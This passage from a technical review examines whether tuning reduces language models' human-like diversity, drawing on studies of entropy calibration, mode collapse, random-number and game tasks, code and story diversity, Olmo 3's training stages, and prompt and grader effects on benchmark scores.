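These studies compare models with different groups of people. Santurkar and colleagues used surveys of US adults. Grief-Albert and colleagues used one from 2019, but their models had learned from text that runs to 2024 or 2025, so some of the measured error may be real change in public opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues relied mainly on the US census, though they found a similar pattern in surveys covering 60 countries.

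The behavioural data come from narrower sources. Psych-201 grew out of a public call on social media for researchers to contribute their experiments. It includes children and participants from many countries, but they were not drawn as a sample of any population. In the games Shapira and colleagues studied, people played against language models, usually without knowing it, and they might have retaliated or cooperated differently if their opponents had been human.

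*SimBench* has the widest coverage, with participants from more than 130 countries. Only 28% of its data come from the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. But just eight of its 20 datasets used representative sampling, and others relied on paid online workers or visitors to a website. *SimBench* also put every question to the models in English, including those that people answered in other languages.

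Anyone who claims that a base model is unbiased therefore has to say which population they are comparing it with. If people in the US and the Afrobarometer countries disagree on a question, the proportions in a model's default answer can't be correct for both. A researcher can choose one population as the standard and use its survey data to measure how far the base and tuned models are from it. The base model then no longer has to stand in for that population, and can serve as the "before" in the comparison.

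## Entropy of base-model text compared with human text

Stories and articles do not have a fixed set of answers to count, as surveys and games do, so researchers often measure the entropy of a model's text instead. Entropy usually falls after tuning, and many researchers interpret this as a loss of human variety.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, convert the average entropy per token, H, into a *branching factor*, exp(H), the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same entropy. In tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, tuning cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of a response, it sometimes fell from about 12 to 1.2. They describe this as reduced diversity and warn that it could reinforce social biases and stifle creativity.

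These figures compare the tuned model with the base model, so they cannot by themselves show that the tuned model's text is less varied than human writing. They would show this if the base model's text had the same entropy as human writing. If the base model's entropy is higher, part of the drop after tuning corrects an error in the base model.

### Entropy calibration

Nobody can compute the entropy of human writing directly, because nobody knows how probable each text was. But a model's log loss on human text can never be lower than the human entropy, which makes a test possible. A model q is *entropy calibrated* with respect to human text p if

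E_{y∼q}[−log q(y)] = E_{y∼p}[−log q(y)]

The left side is the model's entropy, measured on text it generates, and the right side is its log loss on text people wrote. Both use the same model's probabilities, so only the source of the text differs.

In the earlier example, three in four people answer yes. A model that gives yes 75% passes the calibration test because its entropy and log loss are both 0.56 nats. At 60%, its entropy is 0.67 and its log loss 0.61, so its answers are too spread out. At 90%, its entropy is 0.33 and its log loss 0.65, so they are too concentrated. A model that gives yes 50% also passes, with both values at 0.69, even though 75% of people answer yes. A model can therefore pass the test without matching human text, although failing it proves that the two differ.

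### Confidence on exam questions

A better-known kind of calibration is the match between a model's confidence in an answer and its chance of being right. In *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI (2023) tested this on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They grouped the answer options by the probability GPT-4 assigned and checked how often the options in each group were correct. The base model's probabilities were close to the true rates, and tuning made the match significantly worse.

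Later work suggests that the damage to calibration depends on the tuning method. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also had direct preference optimisation, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, since only the first two were trained entirely by minimising log loss.

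Good calibration of this kind is an advantage of base models, but it does not make them neutral. A model that assigns 70% probability to option B on an exam question may be well calibrated even if only 30% of people would choose B. The test also covers only a single short answer, while a long text requires hundreds of predictions, each of which depends on the tokens the model has already produced.

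### Base models ramble more as they go on

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured entropy calibration in Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia models with between about half a billion and 70 billion parameters. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story from an online writing forum or a solution to a programming problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. For each model on each dataset, the researchers compared the entropy of 5,000 generated continuations with the log loss on 5,000 human ones.

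The entropy of the base models' text was well above their log loss on human text, and the gap grew as the text went on. The models' text became less predictable with length, while their log loss on human text stayed roughly level or fell slightly.

Cao and colleagues sorted Wikipedia continuations from Qwen2.5 14B by entropy and printed random excerpts. Those with around 2.5 nats per token read like ordinary, if inaccurate, encyclopedia prose. Those at about 5 nats were incoherent, and one at 7.6 nats was a string of broken words, symbols and scraps of web code. An excerpt at 0.07 nats closely reproduced an existing article about a television episode. Text quality fell when entropy was too high or too low. A base model's high average entropy can therefore come partly from incoherent text rather than from the kind of variety found in human writing.

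Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* that long texts generated by OpenAI's GPT-2 had higher entropy than human text. The model's *perplexity*, the exponential of the log loss, was 23.7 on human text, and the corresponding figure for its own long texts was 61.2. In nats per token, these are 3.17 and 4.11.

### Why a small error grows

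A base model learns by continuing text from the corpus, but when it generates, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Log loss on human text is a poor measure of how well a model continues its own text.

Braverman and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts human text perfectly, except for a small chance at each step of switching permanently to random tokens. Suppose the text is 1,000 tokens long and the chance is one in 1,000. The flaw adds only about 0.001 nats per token to the log loss, but 63% of the generated samples have switched by the end, and about 37% of all generated tokens are random. If human text has an entropy of 3 nats per token and random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 have 10.8, the model's average entropy is almost 6 nats per token.

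They also prove a general limit. If a model's average KL divergence from the true distribution is ε nats per token and the text has T tokens, the gap between log loss and entropy is at most about

√(2εT) × log M

where M is the size of the vocabulary (small correction terms left out). For a fixed ε, the limit rises with the square root of the length. It is a worst case, and once ε is around 1/T it no longer rules out anything, since no model's entropy can exceed log M. The limit therefore allows a model with an excellent log loss to generate nonsense, but only measurements can show how often real models do.

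Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens cause the derailing. Human vocabulary includes many words that hardly anyone uses, and a model has to give each of them some probability. Occasionally it samples one that appeared only once in its training data. It has learned almost nothing about what follows such a word, so it predicts the next words poorly, and those words then become part of the context.

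In their simplified version, a model derails permanently as soon as it produces a token it saw once. If this happens with probability s at each step and adds C nats, the entropy after t tokens is

H_t = H₀ + (1 − (1 − s)^t) × C

With s = 0.1% and C = 3, the excess is 0.29 nats after 100 tokens and 1.9 nats after 1,000.

### Why scale hardly helps for prose

More training data lowers s, because the model sees some rare tokens a second time. But it also introduces new tokens that the model has seen only once. How far these effects cancel out depends on the tail. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^a, then s is proportional to

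m^(1/a − 1)

where m is the number of training tokens. For a close to 1, the exponent is close to zero and more data barely helps. For a = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3.

Cao and colleagues estimated a for each dataset and compared the predicted exponents with how calibration error changed with model size:

| Dataset | Estimated a | Predicted exponent | Measured, older families | Measured, newer families |
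|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

A model ten times as large has a calibration error about 26% smaller if the exponent is −0.13 and 55% smaller if it is −0.35. The match with the theory is encouraging, but three datasets are too few to establish it, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

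They suspect that the newer families (Qwen2.5 and Llama 3) do better because of midtraining on cleaner, less diverse text. If so, these base models may be better calibrated partly because their developers had already narrowed the data. Only Pythia's training details are public, so this is a guess.

### Can models recover?

A model can sometimes recover after producing a rare token. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports that older models could partly recover from a distorted beginning, and that the loss of quality did not grow with the beginning's length. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) likewise disputes the common argument that long answers almost always fail because every token carries the same independent risk of error. But *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still treats earlier errors as adding to later ones, though it adds that most slips do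 no lasting harm and that trouble starts when the model commits to a wrong meaning.

Yang, Li and Holtzman tested recovery directly by replacing the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's text with random ones and letting it continue. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again in both base and tuned models. They also found that base models' entropy usually fell over the course of ordinary generation, the opposite of what Cao and colleagues report.

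The sampling method probably explains much of the disagreement. Yang, Li and Holtzman used *top-p sampling* with p = 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. This excludes most of the rare tokens that could make a base model's text incoherent. The method is common, and they chose it partly for this reason, but the text it produces comes from an altered version of the base model.

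The truncated model is not a neutral baseline either. If the original probabilities are right, up to a tenth of the tokens that people write fall outside the permitted set. The truncated model gives these tokens zero probability, so its log loss on human text is infinite. Truncation has already removed much of the base model's excess variety, so part of the drop in branching factor after tuning could still be a loss of human variety. The published ratios don't show whether it is, because they include no human text.

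### What temperature and tuning do

Lowering the temperature also makes rare tokens less likely. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 and found that entropy fell while log loss rose. In the yes-or-no example, a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect, turning a correct probability of 75% into 90%. In long texts, a lower temperature prevents some derailing but makes the unusual words that people do write less likely.

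Instruction tuning had a similar effect. In Qwen2.5, entropy fell and log loss rose, and both changes were greater in larger models. The largest models had too much entropy before tuning and too little afterward. This pattern across sizes did not hold in every model family.

Llama 3 was an exception, because tuning seemed to increase its calibration error. Cao and colleagues suspected a fault in the configuration of its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, but had not resolved it. Pythia has no tuned version. The clear evidence on tuning therefore comes from only two of the four families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 2.

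In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) give independent evidence that tuning raises log loss. They compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions tuned on human feedback, using nine collections of text that covered four types. The tuned models predicted all four types worse, including the kind of chat conversations that tuning is meant to prepare them for. The gap remained even after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on the same texts.

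Li and colleagues also found that tuning differs from lowering the temperature. When the tuned models continued their own text, their most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with less than 70% for the base models. On human text, however, the tuned models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. A lower temperature would have concentrated the probability on fewer tokens in both cases. Tuning seems to have moved the models towards producing text that they can predict very well, while making their predictions less confident on all other text.

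In principle, a model can lose its excess entropy without a rise in log loss. Braverman and colleagues prove that this can be done by raising the probability of every complete text to the same well-chosen power and rescaling. Doing this exactly would require summing over all possible texts. Cao and colleagues prove that a step-by-step approximation would also work if another model could predict how much entropy each token choice leads to, but they consider their procedure impractical.

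The formula for raters who favour typical text also raises the base model's probabilities to a power, γ. A γ slightly above 1 could therefore bring the base model's text closer to human text, while a large γ would overshoot.

### Splitting a fall in entropy

An invented example shows how much the log loss can reveal about a fall in entropy. All figures are in nats per token and refer to the same prompts:

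- log loss of the base model on human text: 2.0
- entropy of the base model: 2.6
- entropy of the tuned model: 1.7

Tuning lowered the entropy of the model's text by 0.9, from 2.6 to 1.7. The entropy of human text is at most 2.0, so at least 0.6 of the fall removed the base model's excess over human text, and at most 0.3 took the model below the human level. If the entropy of human text is 1.8, the tuned model is only 0.1 below it, and if it is 1.6, the tuned model is still 0.1 above it.

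The model's branching factor fell from 13.5 to 5.5 after tuning, while that of human text is at most 7.4. A researcher who treats the base model as neutral would report a 59% loss, but the loss relative to human text is at most 26%.

Any model's log loss on the human text gives an upper limit on that text's entropy, so it makes sense to use the best predictor available. If a stronger model reached 1.9 with the same tokenizer, the overshoot could be at most 0.2. The human text must also be new to the model, because log loss on a memorised passage can fall far below the entropy of human writing. This is an obvious risk with old Wikipedia articles.

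### The right entropy on the wrong texts

The split is incomplete because entropy measures only how spread out a distribution is. If three in four people answer yes and a model answers yes one time in four, the model's answers have the same entropy as theirs, 0.56 nats. But its log loss on their answers is 1.11 nats, about twice what it would be if the model had the proportions right.

The same can happen with whole texts. Suppose that the tuned model in the invented example has a log loss of 2.5, up from 2.0. Human entropy is part of both figures and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other:

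tuned log loss − base log loss = KL(p ‖ tuned) − KL(p ‖ base) = 0.5

The tuned model is therefore 0.5 nats per token further from human text than the base model, even if its entropy is closer to the human level. Tuning removed much of the nonsense, but it also lowered the probability the model gives to what people write.

As the derailing model shows, log loss hardly penalises a model for adding text that nobody would write, so comparing models on log loss alone will tend to favour the base model. Anyone who compares only entropy can mistake the base model's rambling for variety.

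## Diversity before and after tuning

Entropy counts unpredictable wording as variety even when two answers mean the same thing. Some researchers instead draw several answers to the same prompt and compare them. They usually find that a tuned model's answers are more alike than its base model's, and many call this mode collapse. Whether this is a loss of human variety depends on how many of the base model's answers were any good and how differently people would have answered.

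### How mode collapse got its name

The term "mode collapse" comes from a fault in an older type of generative network. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus (2022) applied it to text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. At a temperature of 1, this model answered the question "Are bugs real?" almost identically every time, explaining that there was no one answer, while the base model davinci gave widely different answers. text-davinci-002 often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue, the model often returned to the same closing sentence.

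Tuning did more than lower the temperature. At T = 1.4 the tuned model's answers hardly changed, and at T = 1.9 they became nonsense before any sensible alternatives appeared.

janus originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and named it in the post's title. janus then learned that OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-002 in another way, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. It also reports that text-davinci-002 collapsed more than RLHF models did, and that some RLHF models had higher entropy than base models. One reader disagreed in a comment, because they had found text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, much more collapsed than text-davinci-002.

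The same reader wondered whether davinci was a fair comparison. OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 on a newer base model, code-davinci-002, so the best-known early example of mode collapse came from comparing a tuned model with a base model it wasn't built on.

Mode collapse therefore doesn't require RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning can also cause it if the training examples are alike, as answers selected for their high ratings may well be.

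Developers also want some of this narrowing. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true and the model's evidence makes it 80% likely. A good assistant says "probably" every time, whereas a text predictor might say yes 80% of the time and no the rest. The assistant's answers vary less, but each one gives the user more information.

### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, chose tasks where predictability is a handicap. They compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions of each. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from successive stages of Tulu 3, an open tuning recipe: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and a final stage of reinforcement learning.

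In the simplest task, each model had to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10, and the researchers collected 1,500 valid answers per model. By a standard measure, the tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. The tuned models favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time.

But the base models also chose 7 most often, and their numbers were clearly less even than a true random generator's. Tuning seems to have strengthened an existing preference, as the theory that raters favour typical text would predict. When West and Potts raised the temperature of the 8-billion-parameter tuned models until their entropy was at least as high as the base model's, the numbers were still less even, because much of the added probability went to outputs that were not valid answers.

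The result changes when a model writes ten numbers in a row. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu versions used the eleven possible numbers more evenly than the base model did, because they avoided repeats. A random sequence usually has about three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, while the tuned models' most often had none. A researcher who looked only at how often each number appeared would wrongly conclude that tuning had made the larger model more random.

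The games give a more practical test. In Rock Paper Scissors, the opponent is a program that reads the model's probabilities and plays whatever beats the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the program searches the model's most likely hiding place. The table shows each 70-billion-parameter model's win percentage minus its loss percentage.

| Player | Rock Paper Scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
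| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after preference optimisation | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in both games, and in hide-and-seek the gap was very large. In Rock Paper Scissors, though, it was far from random, typically giving its most likely move a probability of around one half, compared with one third for a perfect player. The supervised model fell 21 points short of a perfect score, but the base model was already 15 points short before tuning.

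The standard in these tasks is a random number generator, which is a poor model of a person. West and Potts cite research showing that people also favour 7 and avoid repeats when they try to be random. They also found that tuned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which they call a common human habit, while base models didn't consistently do this. Tuning may therefore have made the models behave more like people but perform worse at these tasks. It may also have overshot, since people probably don't choose 7 as often as Llama-Instruct does. West and Potts did not ask any people to play or pick numbers, so their results can't settle this.

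The 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model each wrote five four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Online workers compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. A base-model poem won for originality on all four topics, but none won for pleasantness and only one was the overall favourite. The base model's poems also had the lowest typical rank for preference.

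Four topics are too few to say much about poetry in general, and a contest that rewards the single best poem favors a model with uneven output. The rankings still suggest how training on preferences could make poems more alike. Preference correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08, so raters would reward pleasant poems more reliably than original ones.

### Counting only the answers that work

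A base model can look diverse because many of its answers are broken. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore measure *effective semantic diversity*, which in its simplest form is

number of different valid answers / number of answers sampled

They tested it on computer programs, because a computer can check both parts of the definition. Each of 108 prompts describes some input data and asks for any function that processes it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs count as the same if they return the same outputs on all the inputs, even if their code differs.

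Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 6 run, and all 6 do different things. Its tuned version also writes 32, of which 28 run, but those 28 do only 12 different things. If the score is the number of different things the working programs do, divided by the number of programs written, the base model scores 6/32, or 0.19, and the tuned model scores 12/32, or 0.38. The tuned model repeats itself more but still gives a user twice as many distinct working programs.

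Shypula and colleagues found this kind of reversal in the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. When they used a neural network to measure how different the programs were, without checking whether the programs worked, preference-tuned models were much less diverse than their base models (Cohen's d of −2.29). On effective semantic diversity, the tuned models were more diverse (d of 1.29). For 100 story prompts, where a judge model rated quality and similarity, the corresponding values of d were −4.58 and 1.53.

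Broken programs still affect the result somewhat. The researchers mostly compare models using pairs of programs, and they count a pair as different if one program works and the other is broken. If 16 of 32 programs work and all 16 do the same thing, the score is 0.52, even though the model has produced only one usable idea. The formula for stories avoids this problem by multiplying each pair's difference by the quality of both stories. The ranking also reverses for stories, which makes the overall finding more convincing, though that support depends on the judge model's ratings of quality.

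Among valid programs, Shypula and colleagues found more duplicates from models with preference tuning than from models with supervised fine-tuning alone. But the preference-tuned models gained more diversity by writing valid programs more often than they lost through repetition. This comparison did not include base models, so it cannot show whether the few valid programs they wrote were more varied than the many written by tuned models.

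Effective diversity is the right measure for someone who wants 32 usable ideas. It works less well for judging whether a model has lost human variety, because a tuned model could outscore its base model and still produce fewer kinds of program or story than 32 people would.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues tracked the diversity of answers from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through tuning. They gave 13 versions of the model up to several hundred prompts from each of 15 tasks and drew 16 answers to every prompt. The tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions.

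Their main measure is *semantic distance*. A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. The score is one minus the average similarity across all pairs of answers, so it is zero if all 16 mean the same thing. The *Vendi score* converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. It is 1 for 16 identical answers, 16 for 16 unrelated ones, and 2 for eight copies each of two unrelated answers.

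Whether diversity rises or falls after tuning can depend on how it is measured. On story prompts, the final reasoning model's stories were more similar in meaning than the base model's but more varied in wording. Semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of how many different word sequences appear rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

Olmo 3 has three lines of tuned models. The Think models reason at length before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table shows how much semantic distance each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the 15 tasks.

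| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line's figure for supervised fine-tuning needs some care, because its developers started from the Think model after its own supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model. At that point the Think model had 38% of the base model's diversity, and the second round of fine-tuning raised this to 62%. The same method therefore removed much of the diversity and then restored some of it, depending on the data, as the theory predicts for training that minimises log loss.

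Karouzos and colleagues think the number of source models matters. The Think data consist of reasoning and answers from two models, while the Instruct data draw on several sources. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in content and format, and two lines of models are too few to separate these causes. The researchers ruled out the reasoning itself as the cause. When they made the Think models answer without reasoning first, accuracy fell and the diversity of the answers did not generally recover.

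The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity, because on most of these tasks the training had not changed the model much in any respect. The RL-Zero models solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and about 93% for the final Think model. A training stage that barely changes a model's accuracy probably won't change its diversity much either.

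### One temperature for every model

Diversity depends on the sampling settings, so Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Olmo 3's developers recommend a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.7 for the base model. With those settings, its average semantic distance was 0.368 instead of 0.323. Using the same settings for every model lowered the base model's diversity by about 12%, which is small compared with the 62% loss after tuning.

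This check covers only the base model, and the same temperature can affect a tuned model quite differently. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a base model splits its answers to a question 60/40 and its tuned version splits them 95/5. Two answers drawn at random then differ 48% of the time for the base model and 9.5% of the time for the tuned one, so the tuned model has kept about a fifth of the diversity. At a temperature of 0.6, the figures are 45% and 1.5%, and it has kept only about a thirtieth.

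A low temperature removes a larger share of the variety in a confident model's output than in a less confident one's. The losses of diversity measured for Olmo 3 at a temperature of 0.6 may therefore be larger than those a user would see at 1. Some loss is still likely at 1, since West and Potts found base models less predictable than tuned ones at that temperature.

Matched settings also have an advantage, because at a temperature of 0.6 less of the base model's measured diversity comes from rambling.

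### Removed errors and narrower answers

On six of the tasks, a program can check whether an answer is correct or follows the instructions. Karouzos and colleagues used these tasks to split the loss of diversity into two parts. They measured the semantic distance between all 16 answers, then between only the correct ones. If the distance between correct answers also falls, tuning has narrowed the range of good answers. The rest of the loss comes from wrong answers that the tuned model no longer gives.

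On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions such as a word limit, they attribute 83% of the lost variety to narrowing. The figure is 57–64% on mathematics and lower on two sets of programming problems, at 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. Most of the lost variety in code therefore consisted of programs that did not work.

The exact percentages are uncertain. On MBPP, the average distance between all programs fell by 0.202, from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in the final Think model. Among correct programs, it fell by 0.132, from 0.196 to 0.064. Dividing the second drop by the first gives a narrowing share of 65%, well above the reported 38%. The same calculation gives 95% on IFEval. The reported figures may average over problems or models differently, but percentages that can vary this much with the calculation are only a rough guide.

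The base model's correct answers also come from fewer problems. It solved only half of the geometry problems at least once in 16 attempts, while the final Think model solved 60%. The measure requires at least two correct answers to the same problem, so the comparison is partly between answers to different problems. The problems a base model can solve twice are probably easier than average.

Correct answers varied little even before tuning. On the school mathematics problems, the base model's correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7, and the Think model's scored 1.3. Most people who solve such a problem correctly also do it in one of a few ways. The loss of variety after tuning matters mainly to developers who sample many answers and take the most common one. That method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by 0.4.

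Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so their outputs can't be split this way. Their losses in diversity were among the largest. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and disputed topics, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's semantic distance. In stories, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6. A judge model preferred the tuned model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so tuning evidently removed a lot of bad writing, but nobody knows how much good and unusual writing it also removed.

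### Did alignment cause the fall?

One of the largest reported losses of diversity comes from *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026). Liu put 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, to the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. Each model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and Liu grouped answers that shared enough pairs of neighbouring letters. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average and the tuned model's into 3.58. Liu concludes that alignment caused the fall.

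Because both versions had the same architecture and the same 4-bit compression, the comparison does support the narrower claim that something in Qwen's tuning very probably made these answers more alike. But "alignment" covers several stages, and Qwen has not released a version with only supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison cannot show which stage was responsible.

The size of the drop also depends on answer length. Liu cut every answer off at 40 tokens, about 27 words. On 50 of the questions, the tuned model's answers formed 3.02 groups on average at 40 tokens, but 8.30 at 200 tokens. Ten answers cannot form more than ten groups, so the gap between the base and tuned models at 200 tokens is at most 1.7 groups, compared with 5.7 in the main result.

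Part of this change comes from the measure, because longer texts are less likely to pass Liu's test for similar wording even if they make the same point. Measures based on meaning give very different results. For a tuned Mistral model, the letter-pair method put all ten answers in one group on 1% of questions, while two methods based on meaning did so on 78% and 92% of a smaller set of questions. The numbers of groups those two methods found per question were also almost uncorrelated (0.03). Liu takes this as a sign that the finding is robust, but it is at least as much a reason to doubt what the methods measure.

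Liu's own tests on other model families are the strongest evidence against a general claim about alignment. The table shows the average number of groups after each stage.

| Family | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (built on Mistral 7B) | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 (built on Llama 3.1 8B) | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Both recipes include supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, and Tulu 3 adds reinforcement learning. Zephyr lost about 1.3 groups overall, while Tulu 3 had no significant loss from base to final model. Liu identifies preference optimisation as the main cause because it accounted for most of the questions on which all ten of Zephyr's answers were alike. But supervised fine-tuning lowered the average number of groups just as much, and in Tulu 3 the later stages raised it again.

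Tuning can greatly reduce the variety of a model's answers, but it doesn't have to. The effect depends on both the recipe and the test. Models tuned with the full Tulu recipe kept nearly all their variety in Liu's experiment, but West and Potts found that the random numbers and game moves these models produced were much more predictable than the base model's.

The figure of 9.26 groups out of ten is also hard to interpret. One question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and the correct answer is that they pass through you. Ten well-informed people would all say roughly that, in different words. Liu inspected the base model's answers and describes them as meaningful, but on a test of misconceptions, answers can vary because some of them are wrong.

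### Where people would fall

Measuring how much human variety is lost requires several human answers to each prompt, scored the same way as the models' answers. None of these four studies has such answers. Karouzos and colleagues compared the models' summaries with reference summaries, but only for quality, and one reference per article can't show how much people's summaries differ.

The base model's 16 stories counted as 6.9 different ones and the tuned model's as 2.6, a fall of 4.3. How much of that fall is lost human variety depends on the missing figure, the score for stories by 16 people. If they scored 4, lost human variety would account for 1.4 of the fall, or about a third, and the rest would be excess variety that the base model had and people do not. If they scored 6, the lost share would be 79%, and if they scored 6.9 or more, it would be the whole fall. Sixteen different writers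 would very probably score above 2.6, in which case tuning removed some human variety. Researchers could measure how much, because the story prompts come from WritingPrompts, an online forum where people post their own replies to each prompt.

A few studies come closer to a human comparison. Shypula and colleagues cite an experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He in which people wrote less diverse essays with help from a tuned model than with help from a base model. The writers could reject incoherent suggestions, so the base model's incoherence is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Shypula and colleagues also cite work by Sonia Murthy and colleagues, who studied concepts rather than opinions, as evidence that models may not reflect the diversity of whole populations.

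The best human reference samples are still opinion surveys. If a base model splits 50/50 on a yes-or-no question and its tuned version splits 99/1, much as some models in the survey studies did, two random answers differ 50% of the time before tuning and 2% after.

If people split 55/45 on the question, two people chosen at random would disagree 49.5% of the time, and nearly all of the 48-point fall in disagreement after tuning would be a loss of human variety. If they split 90/10, two people would disagree 18% of the time. Then only 16 of the 48 points, a third, would be a drop below the human level, and the other 32 would be the removal of disagreement that the base model showed but people didn't.

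How much of the collapse is lost human variety therefore depends on the task. The share is probably small for code, where much of what disappeared did not work, and for factual questions with one right answer. It is probably large for stories and for questions that divide people, where the measured losses are also among the largest. A reported loss of 62% or 78% of the base model's diversity is an upper bound on the human variety lost to tuning on that measure, and the true figure could be well below it.

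## Experiments that change only the prompt, the reward or the pretraining data

Comparing a model before and after tuning measures the combined effect of all tuning stages. To find the cause of a difference, researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. They have done this with the prompt, the reward in reinforcement learning, and the text about AI in the pretraining data.

### The same weights with different prompts

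In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. They tried five prompts without changing the model.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Answers in a readable format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default instructions | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The words "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
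| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, a training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Prompt from a study of evaluation methods | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Meaningless placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The placeholder prompt was lorem ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use to fill empty pages, and it scored 19.4 points higher than Qwen's default prompt. Format explains little of this gain, since the prompt that produced the most readable answers ranked third for accuracy. Other random text did not always help, so this passage may have been a lucky choice. But the three ordinary alternative prompts also scored 6 to 14 points above the default.

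The software that marks the answers also adds errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of four configurations of widely used marking software. The auditors rewrote correct answers in mathematically identical forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2, and the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. In another project, changing only how the software extracted the final answer from the response moved scores by up to 10 points.

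These errors are likely to hurt a base model more, because it has had less training in answering in a fixed format. Suppose a base model and its tuned version both solve 60% of the problems. If the software misses 30% of the base model's correct answers and 5% of the tuned model's, it reports scores of 42% and 57%. The tuned model would be no better at mathematics, though the 15-point gain would be real for anyone who relies on that software.

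In a 2025 review of seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu concluded that this kind of problem was common. Most of the papers reported scores for the untrained model that were well below those in Qwen's official releases or in standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below a properly measured starting model. The reviewers attribute the low baseline scores to prompt formats, answer parsing, sampling temperatures, limits on answer length and the lack of worked examples in the prompt, which help a base model by showing it what an answer should look like.

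*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, reported a starting score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while a standardised evaluation measured about 64%. Training with correct rewards raised the score to 78.5%, a gain of 29 points over the first baseline but only about 14 over the second.

However, the second subtraction compares scores from two different set-ups. A better prompt might also have raised the trained model's score, and the gain would then stay close to 29 points. Chandak and colleagues did not re-test the trained models. They concede that it isn't entirely fair to compare a base model that sees worked examples with a trained model that sees none, but they argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt, which requires no training.

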